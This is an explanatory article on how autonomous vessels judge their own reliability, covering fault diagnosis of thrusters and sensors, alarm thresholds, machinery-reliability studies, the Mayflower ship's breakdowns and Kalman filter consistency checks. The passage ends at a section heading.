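# How an autonomous vessel assesses its own trustworthiness: self-monitoring, diagnostics and confidence estimation

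## What a vessel has to judge about itself

An autonomous vessel is a ship or boat whose software does some or all of the work of navigation, which includes keeping a lookout, fixing the position, choosing a course and driving the propellers. A few already exist, including the car ferry *Falco*, developed by Rolls-Royce and the Finnish operator Finferries, and the electric container ship *Yara Birkeland*, developed by Yara and Kongsberg. *Towards adaptive trajectories for mixed autonomous and human-operated ships* (2024) reports that the experimental ferry *MS Wavelab* in Kiel sailed with a captain on board because the law did not yet permit autonomous operation. Even a vessel with nobody aboard normally has people supervising or controlling it from a remote operations centre, which may be ashore or afloat.

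Self-assessment is the vessel's continuous estimate of how far it can rely on its own equipment, perception and decisions. On a crewed ship, officers and engineers do most of this work, much of it without thinking about it, and automation has so far depended on them. For example, *At least as safe as manned shipping* reports that most dynamic positioning systems, which automatically hold a ship in place with its thrusters, still need an operator to deal with errors such as a faulty sensor. If there is no operator, software has to detect the fault.

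### One turn of the control cycle

The *Survey of Deep Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicles in the Marine Environment* (2022) divides the onboard software into three parts that run in a continuous cycle. Navigation works out the state of the vessel and its surroundings from sensor data, guidance plans a path that avoids obstacles and obeys the rules, and control computes the forces the propulsion must deliver. *Solgenia* (2025) describes a test vessel for autonomous water taxis that has all three parts. Its developers ran them together in docking manoeuvres in river currents, both in simulation and on the water.

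The cycle starts with sensors. *MS Wavelab* carries cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), distance sensors and a receiver for AIS, the radio system on which ships broadcast their identity, position and course. A sensor that keeps producing plausible but wrong data is harder to catch than one that stops sending. For example, a compass may repeat its last reading, a film of salt may cover a lens, or a radar that has lost sensitivity may falsely show an empty sea.

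An estimator combines satellite fixes with compass and motion-sensor readings to produce one position and a covariance, which estimates how large the errors are and how they vary together. Standard estimators calculate this covariance from the sensor noise the designer assumed, so the estimated error can stay at two metres even if the satellite fix shifts sideways by fifty.

Detection and tracking turn images and echoes into tracks, which are running estimates of where other vessels are and how they move. If the system never detects a kayak, it creates no track for it, so there is no entry to mark as low-confidence. According to the Kiel paper, onboard sensors give only a local picture, and a passing container ship can hide whatever lies behind it. A track can also continue along the old course, without new detections to support it, after the other vessel has turned.

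Collision avoidance then picks a course and speed. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) describes a three-layer system that uses electronic charts and functions that track and predict obstacles, interpret the traffic rules and assess risk. When collision avoidance fails silently, it has typically made a sound plan based on a wrong picture of the situation.

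Those traffic rules are the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. When two power-driven vessels in sight of each other meet head-on, both turn to starboard. When they cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way, and an overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one ahead. Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to act early and substantially. Rule 17 requires the other, the stand-on vessel, to hold course and speed at first. It may act once the give-way vessel is plainly doing nothing, and must act when the two are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. Rule 8 requires manoeuvres to be made in good time and to be large enough for the other vessel to see. When vessels cannot see each other in fog, there are no stand-on or give-way roles, and Rule 19 requires each vessel to keep a safe speed and avoid a close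 approach. A vessel therefore has to identify the type of encounter to know its duties. A ship approaching from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam is overtaking, while one just forward of that line is crossing, so an error of a few degrees in the estimated heading can change which vessel must give way.

Finally, the vessel has to judge its thrusters. A controller compares where the vessel is with where it should be and commands more or less force. This feedback hides faults because, when a thruster delivers less force than commanded, the controller commands more to compensate. The vessel stays on course, and the only sign of the fault is a command somewhat higher than it used to be.

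### What the crew notices

Before alarms and monitoring systems replaced engine-room watches, junior engineers learned to recognise a shift in a pump's vibration, a faint smell of overheating insulation or a change in the exhaust note, according to gCaptain's *Smarter Ships*. In *Human Expertise as Technology*, Christiansen (2025) collected similar cases from three experienced Norwegian chief engineers. He asked them to imagine entering a familiar engine room and realising that something was wrong although no alarm had sounded. The table lists what they had caught in their careers. The last column gives plausible substitutes, which he did not test.

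| Sense | What the chiefs noticed | A measurement that might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Bad gearbox bearing, missing tooth in a thruster gear wheel, failing air compressor, faulty diesel inlet valve | Microphones or vibration sensors |
| Heat on the skin | Thruster overload from a worn bearing | Temperature in the thruster compartment |
| Vibration underfoot | Speed regulator stuck at full throttle on the approach to a port | Commanded speed against actual speed |
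| Force needed to open the engine-room door | Fans running backwards, tripped switches, dead fan motors | Air pressure inside against outside |
| Smell | Small leaks of fuel and coolant | Gas sensors, tank levels |

Some of these are easy to replace. Detecting the stuck regulator only required comparing the speed ordered with the speed the ship was making, and a computer does that better than a chief engineer who has to telephone the bridge. A sensor that checks only whether a fan's motor is turning will miss that someone has wired the fan the wrong way round, whereas the chief could check the result of the whole ventilation system by pushing the door. Smell looks hardest to replace, and it matters because the chiefs told Christiansen that the monitoring system almost never detected fuel leaks.

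Sound is somewhere in between. Christiansen proposes that the value of a detection grows with the observer's experience and with the rate at which the sound spectrum changes. He adds that software doing this automatically must compare recordings made under similar load, because an engine sounds different at another throttle setting or trim. Noticing a change is also not enough, since in the inlet valve case the chief heard it, decided not to intervene, and lost the engine.

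The study is small, and its informants had all become lecturers and were recalling their own successes. It does not count the times a chief felt that something was wrong but found nothing, or missed a real fault. It does show that a person could detect some faults that the installed sensors did not.

Officers on the bridge also cross-check their instruments. In a choppy sea, an officer expects the radar to show some clutter from the waves and grows suspicious when there is none. By looking out of the window, the officer can check the radar, the chart and the satellite position at once. A crewless ship has to replace the cross-checks that the officer and the engineer supplied, at least for every fault that could disable or misdirect the ship before the next port, though it need not carry them out in the same way.

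### Broken, uncertain, or out of bounds

"Can the system be relied on?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

A vessel has to judge whether any of its parts is broken. Engineers distinguish a fault, an abnormal condition that can lead to failure, from the failure itself, which is the loss of the part's function. For example, a worn bearing is a fault, while a thruster that no longer turns has failed. Self-assessment is most useful when a fault has appeared but has not yet caused a failure.

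A vessel has to judge how uncertain its outputs are, even when its sensors are working properly. In heavy rain, a radar with no faults gives a poor estimate of a small boat's speed. The radar doesn't need repair, but the vessel needs an accurate estimate of the error, and perhaps more time or another sensor.

*Are conditions outside what the designers built the system for?* A vessel's operational envelope is the stated set of conditions in which it is designed and approved to operate, covering sea area, traffic, wind, waves, visibility and the state of its own equipment. Each system on board also has narrower limits. Under the code for autonomous ships in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), such a system should be able to detect whether it is within those limits. A ship can remain inside its envelope while one system is outside its limits, as when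 fog makes the cameras unusable but the designers planned for the ship to continue on radar.

A vessel has to judge separately whether its equipment is working, how certain its estimates are, and whether the scene resembles its software's training data. A camera may work flawlessly, and the software may assign a confidence of 0.95 to its output, even when the scene is unlike anything in the training data. These problems also need different responses. Switching to a spare replaces a broken camera but doesn't help with an unfamiliar scene, because the spare feeds the same software. Slowing down helps with uncertainty because it allows time for more measurements, but it won't repair a faulty bearing.

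### Trustworthiness and trust

*Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2025) finds no unified definition of trustworthiness in the literature and links it to reliability, describing a trustworthy system as one "we can rely on" to be right. This definition suits perception. For a whole ship, Searle's 2019 conference paper, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Manned and Unmanned Ships*, defines trustworthiness as the ability to perform a function on demand without undesired influence or risk of causing harm, and grades it in levels. Under either definition, trustworthiness is a fact about the system, namely whether relying on it is warranted.

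Trust is whether people actually rely on the vessel. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, warn that opaque neural networks can undermine operators' trust, and that operators become more stressed and make worse decisions when their picture of the situation differs from the system's. Too much trust is at least as dangerous. After watching two hundred uneventful voyages, an operator may trust a ship whose radar began to degrade last week.

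In self-assessment, a vessel estimates its own trustworthiness. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes "machine self-confidence" as a machine's own view of its ability to carry out a task, given uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its reasoning and execution. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) uses the term "competency assessment" for evaluating how far an agent has a particular competence. Both describe estimates, which can be wrong, and an operator who relies on a wrong estimate may trust the vessel too much or too little.

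### Judging without the right answer

The main difficulty is that a vessel under way can seldom check its estimates against the true values. If it estimates that a fishing boat is 1.2 nautical miles away and making eight knots, it will almost never receive the real figures. It can check its own position against a surveyed berth or a charted lighthouse, and larger ships report their movements by AIS, though those reports depend on the other ship's equipment and many small craft send none. For most outputs at most moments, the vessel has to infer its errors indirectly.

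A vessel can check for consistency by comparing a sensor's reading with what a model of the ship predicts. The difference, called the residual, should stay small. But a large residual does not show whether the sensor or the model is wrong. If the model uses the wrong water current, its predictions will differ from the readings of a good sensor.

Redundancy lets a vessel check a sensor against another sensor or even another ship. *Towards adaptive trajectories for mixed autonomous and human-operated ships* assumes that future ferries will broadcast to each other what they perceive, and *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* combines the judgements of several machines to test whether a group is describing its surroundings correctly. These comparisons can miss errors that have a shared cause. For example, two satellite receivers on one mast use the same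 signals, so interference can shift both reported positions by the same amount and leave them in agreement.

The vessel can also use records of past performance, such as how often a detector was right in trials or how a pump has behaved since its overhaul. These records apply to conditions similar to those in which they were compiled. Searle adds that missing information is itself a reason for low trust, a point designers easily forget. When a monitoring signal disappears, the state of the equipment is unknown, so a display that stays green because it has no data is misleading.

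### Alarms and thresholds

A monitor is a program that checks another part of the system and raises an alarm when that part appears unreliable. The simplest kind raises an alarm when a value crosses a set limit, called a threshold. Searle lists five triggers: the signal is lost, it crosses a hard limit at which function is known to suffer significantly, it crosses a softer warning limit, it becomes noisier, or its usual level drifts. A false alarm is one raised when nothing is wrong, and a missed alarm is a failure to raise one when something is wrong.

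Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection of real faults. Suppose a monitor checks a residual once a second, and in a healthy system the readings are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. If the alarm sounds whenever the residual is more than *k*σ from zero, the chance of a false alarm at each check is 2[1 − Φ(*k*)], where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If a fault shifts the mean by σ, the chance of catching it at each check is about 1 − Φ(*k* − 1), and the average wait in seconds is one divided by that chance.

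| Threshold | False alarms while healthy | Average wait after a shift of 1σ |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 233 a day | 44 seconds |
| 4σ | 5 or 6 a day | 12 minutes |
| 5σ | 1 in 20 days | Nearly 9 hours |

No one will heed a monitor that raises 233 alarms a day, and an alarm that arrives after nine hours is too late for a ship in a narrow channel. If the monitor instead averages 25 readings before each test and sets its threshold at four standard deviations of that average, it gives a false alarm about every four or five days and detects the shift in roughly 40 seconds. These figures assume that the errors in successive readings are independent. Satellite position errors can drift over minutes, so 25 successive readings may all contain nearly the same error, and averaging them then helps little.

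The right threshold depends on the consequences of each mistake. A needless stop wastes fuel in open water, but in a busy fairway it puts an obstacle in front of other ships.

### A voyage in fog

An invented coastal cargo ship, 80 metres long and 15 metres wide, serves as an example. It travels at ten knots along the middle of a channel 200 metres wide. Nobody is on board, and one operator supervises it from shore. The ship has two stern thrusters, satellite receivers, a compass, radar, lidar, cameras and AIS.

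Fog reduces visibility to 300 metres. The cameras and detection software still produce images and confidence scores, but the images are now grey and the scores may be unreliable. A ferry approaching on the starboard bow is detected only by radar and AIS, so Rule 19 now applies instead of the crossing rule.

Then the satellite position begins to drift sideways at 0.1 metres a second. The controller keeps the reported position on the centreline, so the real ship moves the other way. It steers about one degree off the channel's direction, as it would in a cross-current of a fifth of a knot. After a quarter of an hour the side of the hull is at the edge of the channel. One clue is a growing disagreement between radar, which measures the ferry's position relative to the ship, and AIS, which gives the ferry's absolute position. The gap reaches 60 metres after ten minutes, but a fault in the ferry's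 own equipment would produce the same gap.

Meanwhile the port thruster starts delivering only 80 per cent of its commanded thrust. Total thrust falls by a tenth, and since resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, the ship loses about half a knot. A gentle head current would slow it over the ground by the same amount. The operator ashore sees a ship in the middle of the channel, running slightly late, with no alarms.

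## Diagnosing faults in machinery, thrusters and sensors

The software on the cargo ship in the fog already has enough data to flag a possible fault in the port thruster, because it has data on the thrust it ordered and the ship's resulting speed. Fault diagnosis processes these data in a fixed order. The program first computes a residual, which is the sensor's reading minus the model's prediction. It then tests whether the residual is too large to be noise. If so, it compares several residuals to find the faulty part, and then estimates how much function that part has lost.

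### From a prediction to a residual

For forward motion the model can be a single equation:

m · dU/dt = T_port + T_starboard − c · U²

Here m is the ship's mass, U its speed through the water, T the thrust from each thruster and c a constant for hull resistance. At steady speed the left side is zero, so thrust equals resistance. Suppose the software orders 50 kilonewtons from each thruster, enough for ten knots. If the port thruster delivers only 40, the total drops from 100 to 90 and the ship settles at 10 × √0.9, or about 9.5 knots. The model still predicts ten knots because its input is the thrust ordered, so the residual is about minus half a knot.

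A program can also compute a residual from the tracking error, the difference between the vessel's actual and desired position and heading. *Tracking Error Based Fault Tolerant Scheme for Marine Vehicles with Thruster Redundancy* (2025) combines the position errors x and y and the heading error ψ into one number, R = √(x² + y² + c₁ψ²), where c₁ sets the weight of the heading error. The tracking error jumps at each corner of a waypoint route even when nothing is broken, so the method adds a term to the alarm threshold to allow for sharp changes in the planned path.

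Tracking error is less useful for diagnosis once feedback has corrected it. *MCE-based Direct FTC Method for Dynamic Positioning of Underwater Vehicles* (2025) uses the same formula on a vehicle whose thrusters fail one after another. The residual spikes at each failure and then falls back, so it shows when the fault occurred but gives little help afterwards in finding the faulty thruster. The commanded force is more useful for that because it shifts with every new fault, while the force actually acting on the vehicle returns to its old value.

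### Adding up small discrepancies

A fixed threshold on single readings is slow to catch a small, lasting shift. The cumulative-sum test is faster because it keeps a running total:

g(k) = max(0, g(k−1) + r(k) − v)

The total g starts at zero, r(k) is the residual at step k, and the alarm sounds when g exceeds a limit h. The allowance v is subtracted at every step, so g keeps returning to zero in a healthy system.

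Suppose the test runs one step a minute and the residual, scaled so that lost speed is positive, averages 0.8 when the port thruster weakens. With v = 0.3, each step adds 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 to the total, ignoring noise. The total equals the limit, h = 3, at the sixth step and exceeds it at the seventh, which raises the alarm. A milder fault with a mean residual of 0.4 adds only 0.1 a step and takes 31 steps to raise the alarm. If the mean residual is below 0.3, only noise can push the total over the limit.

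The choice of v comes from comparing two hypotheses: that the mean has shifted by μ, and that nothing has changed. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, each reading r adds (μ/σ²)(r − μ/2) to the log odds of a shift. Since μ/σ² is constant, the running sum of r − μ/2 is proportional to the total evidence for a shift. A designer who wants to catch a shift of μ therefore sets v to μ/2, so v = 0.3 suits a shift of 0.6.

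The limit h depends on how noisy the residuals are. If the one-minute residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, the settings above almost never give a false alarm. If the standard deviation is 1.0, they give one about every 50 steps, so h has to be much higher.

Two cumulative sums, one for each direction, with v = 0.5σ and h = 11.7σ, give false alarms as rarely as the earlier monitor that averaged 25 readings. They detect a shift of one standard deviation in about 24 seconds on average, compared with roughly 40 for that monitor. They are faster because they don't need a full block of readings. Both methods assume that successive errors are independent.

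### Which part is at fault

One residual can reveal that something is wrong, but to identify the fault, the program needs several that respond differently to different faults. The table gives the residual patterns for the cargo ship, which has a deckhouse at the stern and a speed log that measures speed through the water. Each entry shows how the reading differs from what the model predicts from the ordered thrust, and a dash means no difference.

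| Cause | Speed over the ground | Speed through the water | Rate of turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak port thruster | Low | Low | To port |
| Weak starboard thruster | Low | Low | To starboard |
| Gust on the port bow | Low | Low | To port |
| Head wind, or weed on the hull | Low | Low | – |
| Current from ahead | Low | – | – |
| Speed log reading low | – | Low | – |

The current and the faulty speed log each produce a distinct pattern in the three residuals, so the program can identify them. A weak port thruster produces the same pattern as a gust on the port bow, which slows the ship and pushes the stern away so that the bow swings into the wind. The program can therefore detect that one of the two is present, but not which. Without the speed log, it also could not distinguish a head wind from a head current.

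If the ship presents 150 square metres to the air and has a drag coefficient of 0.8, a head wind of only about 15 knots reduces the net forward force by 10 kilonewtons, as much as the thruster fault does.

A wind sensor can help separate the causes, and so can a measurement of sideways drift, because a gust pushes the ship sideways while a thruster pointing straight aft does not. The software can also test for a weak port thruster by halving its order for a minute and making up the difference on the starboard side. The force lost to a weak thruster would then halve, whereas the force of a steady wind would stay the same. This difference never appears on a long straight leg with constant orders. However, the test disturbs the ship's heading, which is undesirable in a narrow channel in fog.

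*Fault-Tolerant Control Allocation* (2013) isolates faults in a simulated ship with azimuth thrusters, which swivel to push in any direction. Each thruster has its own residual. When a thruster gradually develops a fault, it can be identified because its residual, unlike the others, has almost no component along one particular direction. The simulation includes a steady current and oscillating waves, but it assumes that their combined force stays below a known limit. For a real ship, the designer has to guess that limit. If the guess is too low, heavy weather can trigger the alarm, while small faults can go undetected if it is too high.

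Some faults cannot be told apart however good the sensors are. For its underwater vehicle, *MCE-based Direct FTC Method* notes that the simultaneous failure of three thrusters is in principle indistinguishable from a fault in the remaining one. Losses of the right sizes in three thrusters can add up to the same missing force and turning moment as a loss in the fourth. Programs usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming that only one part fails at a time, which is reasonable for worn bearings but much less so after a grounding or a fire.

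### How large the fault is

Once the program suspects a fault, it can estimate the damage from the same residuals. Suppose the cargo ship's thrusters sit four metres either side of the centreline, and the residuals show 10 kilonewtons of forward force missing and an unexplained turning moment of 40 kilonewton-metres to port. Dividing the moment by the force gives four metres, which matches the port thruster's position. Dividing the missing 10 kilonewtons by the 50 ordered from that thruster gives a loss of 20 per cent. If the data are noisy, the program instead fits a loss to each thruster in turn and keeps the fit that best matches the residuals.

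*Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes* (2026) tested the whole sequence on an underwater vehicle. Moving horizon estimation fits the equations of motion to a sliding window of recent measurements and estimates the total force that the equations do not account for. Part of that force comes from model error rather than a fault, because no set of equations describes a vehicle's drag perfectly. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns from data and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, estimates this part, and the remainder is the residual. For each thruster, the program then computes how much better the residual fits a weak thruster than no fault, and raises an alarm when that statistic crosses a threshold.

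The experimenters cut thruster 2 completely in one run and thruster 3 in another, while a person steered the vehicle remotely. In a third run, under automatic control, they reduced thruster 0 to a quarter of its effectiveness. When thruster 2 failed, its statistic crossed the threshold, but the statistics for healthy thrusters also rose because several thrusters push the vehicle in similar ways. The statistic for thruster 2 stayed clearly the highest, which was enough to identify it as the faulty thruster, assuming there was only one fault. After the fault in thruster 3 was detected, the thruster's estimated effectiveness converged to the true value of zero.

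This is good evidence that the sequence works on real hardware. But these faults were easier to detect than the cargo ship's, because they removed at least three-quarters of a thruster's force rather than 20 per cent, and the vehicle was under water, away from the wind that disturbs a surface ship.

### Checking the sensors

The methods described so far depend on reliable readings, so the sensors need checking too. Most marine electronics test themselves. At start-up, a device checks its memory and power supply, and while running it may report a lost signal or a value outside the possible range. A watchdog timer restarts a computer that has stopped responding. These simple built-in tests catch many failed components, but they don't check whether the device's measurements are correct. The satellite receiver on the cargo ship could pass them all while the position it reported drifted out of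 the channel.

Comparing duplicate sensors catches some faults that self-tests miss. If two compasses read 090 and 097 degrees, at least one is wrong, but the program can't tell which. If a third reads 091, the program can take the middle value and mark the 097 as suspect. If each compass is wrong one per cent of the time and the errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if five per cent of each compass's errors come from a cause that affects all three, such as a wrong setting in shared software, that cause alone makes the middle value wrong 0.05 per cent of the time. Beyond a certain point, it is therefore better to add a different kind of sensor than another copy.

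Dittmann and Blanke (2022) describe a design that follows this principle in *Risk mitigation by design of autonomous maritime automation systems*. Their vessel, the *GreenHopper*, is a 12-metre harbour bus for 25 passengers with two steerable thrusters. It detects objects with cameras, radar and lidar and cross-checks them against the electronic chart, satellite position and AIS. The software also isolates modules that behave abnormally, so that a fault in one does not spread to the rest. Data on the ship's motion and the state of its propulsion goes to the remote operations centre, so people ashore may notice what the software has missed.

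### Learning what normal looks like

Equations of motion describe thrusters reasonably well, but there is no simple equation for the temperature of a worn exhaust valve. Engineers therefore also build models from records of healthy operation. *Digital Twin for Autonomous Surface Vessels* (Menges and Rasheed, 2024) reviews the measurements involved. Vibration can reveal misalignment, imbalance or a deteriorating bearing, and particles in the lubricating oil reveal wear. Infrared cameras detect hot spots caused by electrical faults or friction.

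One method in their review monitors a diesel engine with data from 46 sensors. It stores readings from fault-free running, finds those most similar to the current readings, and averages them, giving the closest matches the most weight. This average is the prediction. Subtracting it from the current readings gives a residual, so the later steps of diagnosis work as before.

Another study in Menges and Rasheed's review used the Mahalanobis distance to detect faults in an engine's valve system from temperatures alone. For a set of readings x with healthy average μ and covariance S, this distance is √[(x − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ)]. It measures how unusual a combination of readings is, given which ones normally rise and fall together. Suppose the exhaust temperatures of two cylinders each have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and their correlation is 0.9 because both follow the engine's load. If both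 are 15 degrees above average, the distance is 1.5, which is unremarkable. If one is 15 degrees above and the other 15 below, the distance is 6.7, even though each temperature on its own is well inside any sensible limit.

However, such a method needs records of the healthy engine in every condition in which it will run. If all the data come from summer, the first winter voyage may set off a false alarm. The distance also shows only that the readings are unusual. To identify a fault such as a leaking valve, the program needs either examples of that fault, which are scarce on well-kept ships, or an engineer to interpret the pattern.

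A digital twin is a virtual copy of a vessel or machine that receives data from the real one. Menges and Rasheed grade twins from level 0, a model with no connection to the ship, to level 5, a twin that controls it. Level 2 is the diagnostic twin, which monitors the equipment's condition and watches for cyberattacks. It supplies the predictions used to calculate the residuals, and it can estimate quantities that no sensor measures directly.

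A twin that continuously corrects itself to match the ship can hide gradual wear. If the port thruster loses one per cent of its thrust a week and the twin readjusts its thrust coefficient every night, the residual stays near zero while the thruster wears out. Designers can avoid this by comparing the ship with a frozen copy of the model from the last overhaul, or by monitoring the adjustments themselves, since a 20 per cent drop in the thrust coefficient indicates that the thruster has deteriorated.

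### How long the machinery can run alone

Engine rooms have run without a continuous watch for decades. Dittmann and Blanke explain that the periodically unattended machinery space, an established concept, combines monitoring and alarms so that engineers can keep nearly normal working hours. Someone must still be aboard to answer the alarms. If nobody is aboard, the owner needs to know how long the machinery will run without human intervention. BahooToroody, Abaei and colleagues (2022), in *On reliability assessment of ship machinery system in different autonomy degree*, call this period the trusted operational time.

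The same group calculated figures in *Prognostic health management of repairable ship systems through different autonomy degree* (2022), using data from three cargo ships with vehicle ramps. The ships were 14 to 18 years old, worked in the Mediterranean and had the same arrangement of machinery around a four-stroke diesel. From alarm records, maintenance records and engine logbooks, the group extracted the times of inspections, scheduled maintenance, unplanned replacements and failures. They then assessed which of these events would have left the ship in an unsafe state if the people who dealt with them had been absent. The answer depends on the ship's degree of autonomy, which they classified using the IMO's four-step scale.

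| Degree of autonomy | Events that end the unattended period | Mean time | 95% interval for β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: remote control, crew aboard | Failures and replacements | 47 weeks | 2.6 to 127 weeks |
| 3: remote control, nobody aboard | The same, plus maintenance | 17 weeks | 2.2 to 45 weeks |
| 4: fully autonomous | The same, plus inspections | 3 weeks | 1.1 to 6.2 weeks |

The method assumes that events occur at a rate λ(t) = (α/β)(t/β)^(α−1). The parameter β sets the typical time between events, and α describes whether they become more frequent with time (above one) or less (below one). Bayesian inference starts with a broad range of possible values for both parameters and narrows it using the data. The narrowed range cannot be calculated directly from a formula, so the researchers used a computer to draw 300,000 samples of the parameters in proportion to how well they fit. This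 gives a distribution for each parameter, which shows how uncertain its value remains when the data set is small. For full autonomy, α averages 1.02 but could lie anywhere from 0.84 to 1.21. BahooToroody and colleagues conclude from the average that events depend on time, but the interval includes values above and below one, so events could be becoming either more or less frequent.

Three weeks is a mean, and it is close to the 500 hours that the European MUNIN project set as its goal for an uncrewed voyage. With the average parameters, the formula gives a ship only about a 38 per cent chance of running three weeks without one of the listed events. For a 95 per cent chance, the owner could leave the machinery unattended for little more than a day.

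In another respect the estimate is too pessimistic. It counts a scheduled inspection as the end of safe running, but missing an inspection does not in itself stop an engine. The three-week figure therefore partly reflects how often the manufacturer's manual requires inspections. Sensors that replaced some of those inspections would lengthen it, but the study deliberately excludes such self-monitoring.

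Spare equipment is the other way to gain time. In *A probabilistic model to evaluate the resilience of unattended machinery plants*, Abaei, Hekkenberg and colleagues (2022) simulated 1,000 days of operation for the weakest parts of an engine room, those whose failure stops the ship at once. Without spares, these parts began to degrade after 15 days. With one spare each for the cooling pumps and the seal where the propeller shaft leaves the hull, degradation began after 82 days, although the gearbox, cylinder cover and turbocharger still had no spares. They rightly warn against applying the numbers to other ships, because the model rests on one engine-room layout and a survey that sorts failures into broad frequency classes.

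Their calculation also assumes that the ship always notices a failure and switches to the spare. Noticing failures depends on diagnosis, and missing even a small share of them greatly increases the risk. A pump with a constant failure rate might have a nine or ten per cent chance of failing during a voyage. An identical spare with perfect switching cuts the risk of losing pumping to about 0.5 per cent. If the ship misses one pump failure in ten, the risk is 1.4 per cent, nearly three times as high.

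### The Mayflower's breakdowns

The Mayflower Autonomous Ship, a 50-foot crewless research vessel run by the non-profit ProMare with IBM as technology partner, is a practical test of how useful a diagnosis is when nobody aboard can make repairs. According to IBM's *The Mayflower Autonomous Ship Project* (2021), it set out across the Atlantic on 15 June 2021 and lost full power on the evening of the 17th. The support team concluded from a remote assessment that the generator probably had a mechanical fault that someone would have to repair in person, and ordered the ship home. It ran under its own power for 30 hours, slowed to about three knots, and then loitered to save electricity for communications until a support boat arrived.

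Back ashore, ProMare found a fracture in the flexible metal coupling between the generator and its exhaust. Fortune (2021) also reported a broken exhaust pipe. The Maritime Executive's *Updated* (2022) adds that the fracture let diesel fuel leak out, which IBM's account does not mention. If fuel did leak, this was the kind of fault Christiansen's chief engineers used to find by smell.

The second attempt left Plymouth on 27 April 2022. On 6 May the team again suspected the generator, and the batteries had fallen to 42 per cent by the last report before the ship diverted to the Azores. Engineers who met it there traced the problem to a failed isolation switch. The ship sailed again on 20 May. The Maritime Executive's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship Diverts After Second Mechanical Failure* (2022) reports that a fault appeared on 28 and 29 May in the circuit that charges the generator's starter batteries,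 and that on 30 May the team had to switch to the backup navigation computer. They chose Halifax as the nearest practical port. Another vessel brought the Mayflower in for the last 186 miles, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship Completes Atlantic Crossing in Canada* (2022). It arrived on 5 June, 39 days after leaving Plymouth, instead of the planned three weeks or so.

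IBM's Rob High told CBS News that the autonomous system had worked flawlessly but that "mechanically, we did run into problems". Separating the two suits a software company, but a ship's owner judges the voyage as a whole.

In both years, people ashore traced the trouble to the generator or the equipment around it, but it took people with tools to find the exact part, in 2021 and again in the Azores. The remote diagnosis could not restore power, but it let the team turn back or pick a port while some power was left. By contrast, the team could switch to a spare navigation computer from shore because one was already installed.

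The Mayflower was stopped by failures in minor parts, including an exhaust coupling, an isolation switch and a charging circuit. None of these is among the seven critical components in the simulation by Abaei and colleagues, although that simulation concerns a much larger ship. An estimate of how long a ship can run unattended covers only the failures included in the model.

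## Checking position fixes and ship tracks against their stated errors

The cargo ship in the fog had a second fault, in its satellite position, which was drifting sideways at 0.1 metres a second and taking the ship towards the edge of the channel. The ship cannot compare its fixes with its true position, but it can test whether each new fix is as accurate as its software estimates. The software makes this estimate with a Kalman filter, the standard estimator in navigation. Trackers use the same kind of filter to follow other vessels.

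### Where the covariance comes from

A Kalman filter alternates between two steps. It predicts the ship's position from the last estimate and a model of its motion, and widens the stated error to allow for what the model leaves out. When a fix arrives, it moves the prediction part of the way towards the fix and narrows the stated error again. For a single coordinate, such as the distance across the channel, the calculation is:

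Predict: P⁻ = P + Q

Weigh: K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

Correct: x = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻) and P = (1 − K)P⁻

x⁻ is the predicted position, z is the fix, and P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the estimate. Q is the variance that errors in the motion model add at each step, and R is the variance of the fix. With several coordinates, P, Q and R become covariance matrices.

Suppose a fix arrives every ten seconds, the designer assumes that its standard deviation is 4 metres (R = 16), and Q is 3.24. The filter then settles at P⁻ = 9 and K = 9/25 = 0.36. If a fix lies 5 metres to port of the prediction, the filter moves its estimate 1.8 metres to port and reports a standard deviation of 2.4 metres.

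The fix z appears in the formula for the position but not in the formulas for P, so the stated error depends only on Q and R, which the designer chose. Suppose the fixes actually have a standard deviation of 8 metres, perhaps because signals are bouncing off cranes. The filter still reports 2.4 metres, although the standard deviation of its actual error is now 4.0 metres. The fixes arrive on time, the positions look plausible and the arithmetic is correct, but a planner that keeps three standard deviations clear of a pier will allow 7 metres when it should allow 12.

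### Weighing a residual

Engineers call the residual of a Kalman filter the innovation. Its size means little by itself, because a residual of 50 metres would be alarming from a satellite receiver but ordinary from a radar at long range. The filter therefore has to compare the residual's size with the expected size.

The residual ν contains the error of the prediction and the error of the measurement. If the two are independent, their covariances add:

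S = HP⁻Hᵀ + R

The matrix H picks out the quantities that the sensor measures. For a single coordinate, ν²/S compares the squared residual with its expected value, so it averages one. With several coordinates, the errors may differ in size and vary together. Factoring S as LLᵀ and calculating u = L⁻¹ν gives components that are uncorrelated and have a variance of one. The sum of their squares is

uᵀu = νᵀS⁻¹ν

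This is the normalised innovation squared (NIS), the square of the Mahalanobis distance used earlier on engine temperatures, with the filter's prediction in place of the healthy average. According to *Kalman Filter Tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2019), a consistent filter has an average NIS about equal to the number of measured quantities, and if the errors are normally distributed, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution with that many degrees of freedom.

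For two coordinates, the chance that the NIS exceeds c is e^(−c/2), which makes the 95% limit −2 ln 0.05, or 5.99. Suppose a radar track has a residual of 30 metres east and 40 metres north. If the stated standard deviation of the residual is 20 metres in each direction, with no correlation, the NIS is 30²/20² + 40²/20² = 2.25 + 4 = 6.25, which is above the limit. If the stated standard deviation is 30 metres, the same residual gives an NIS of 1 + 1.78 = 2.78, which is well below the limit.

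A designer can therefore stop the test from raising alarms by overstating the errors. But the vessel then keeps further from everything than it needs to, and it may find no acceptable path in a narrow channel.

### Many steps, discarded echoes and the true state

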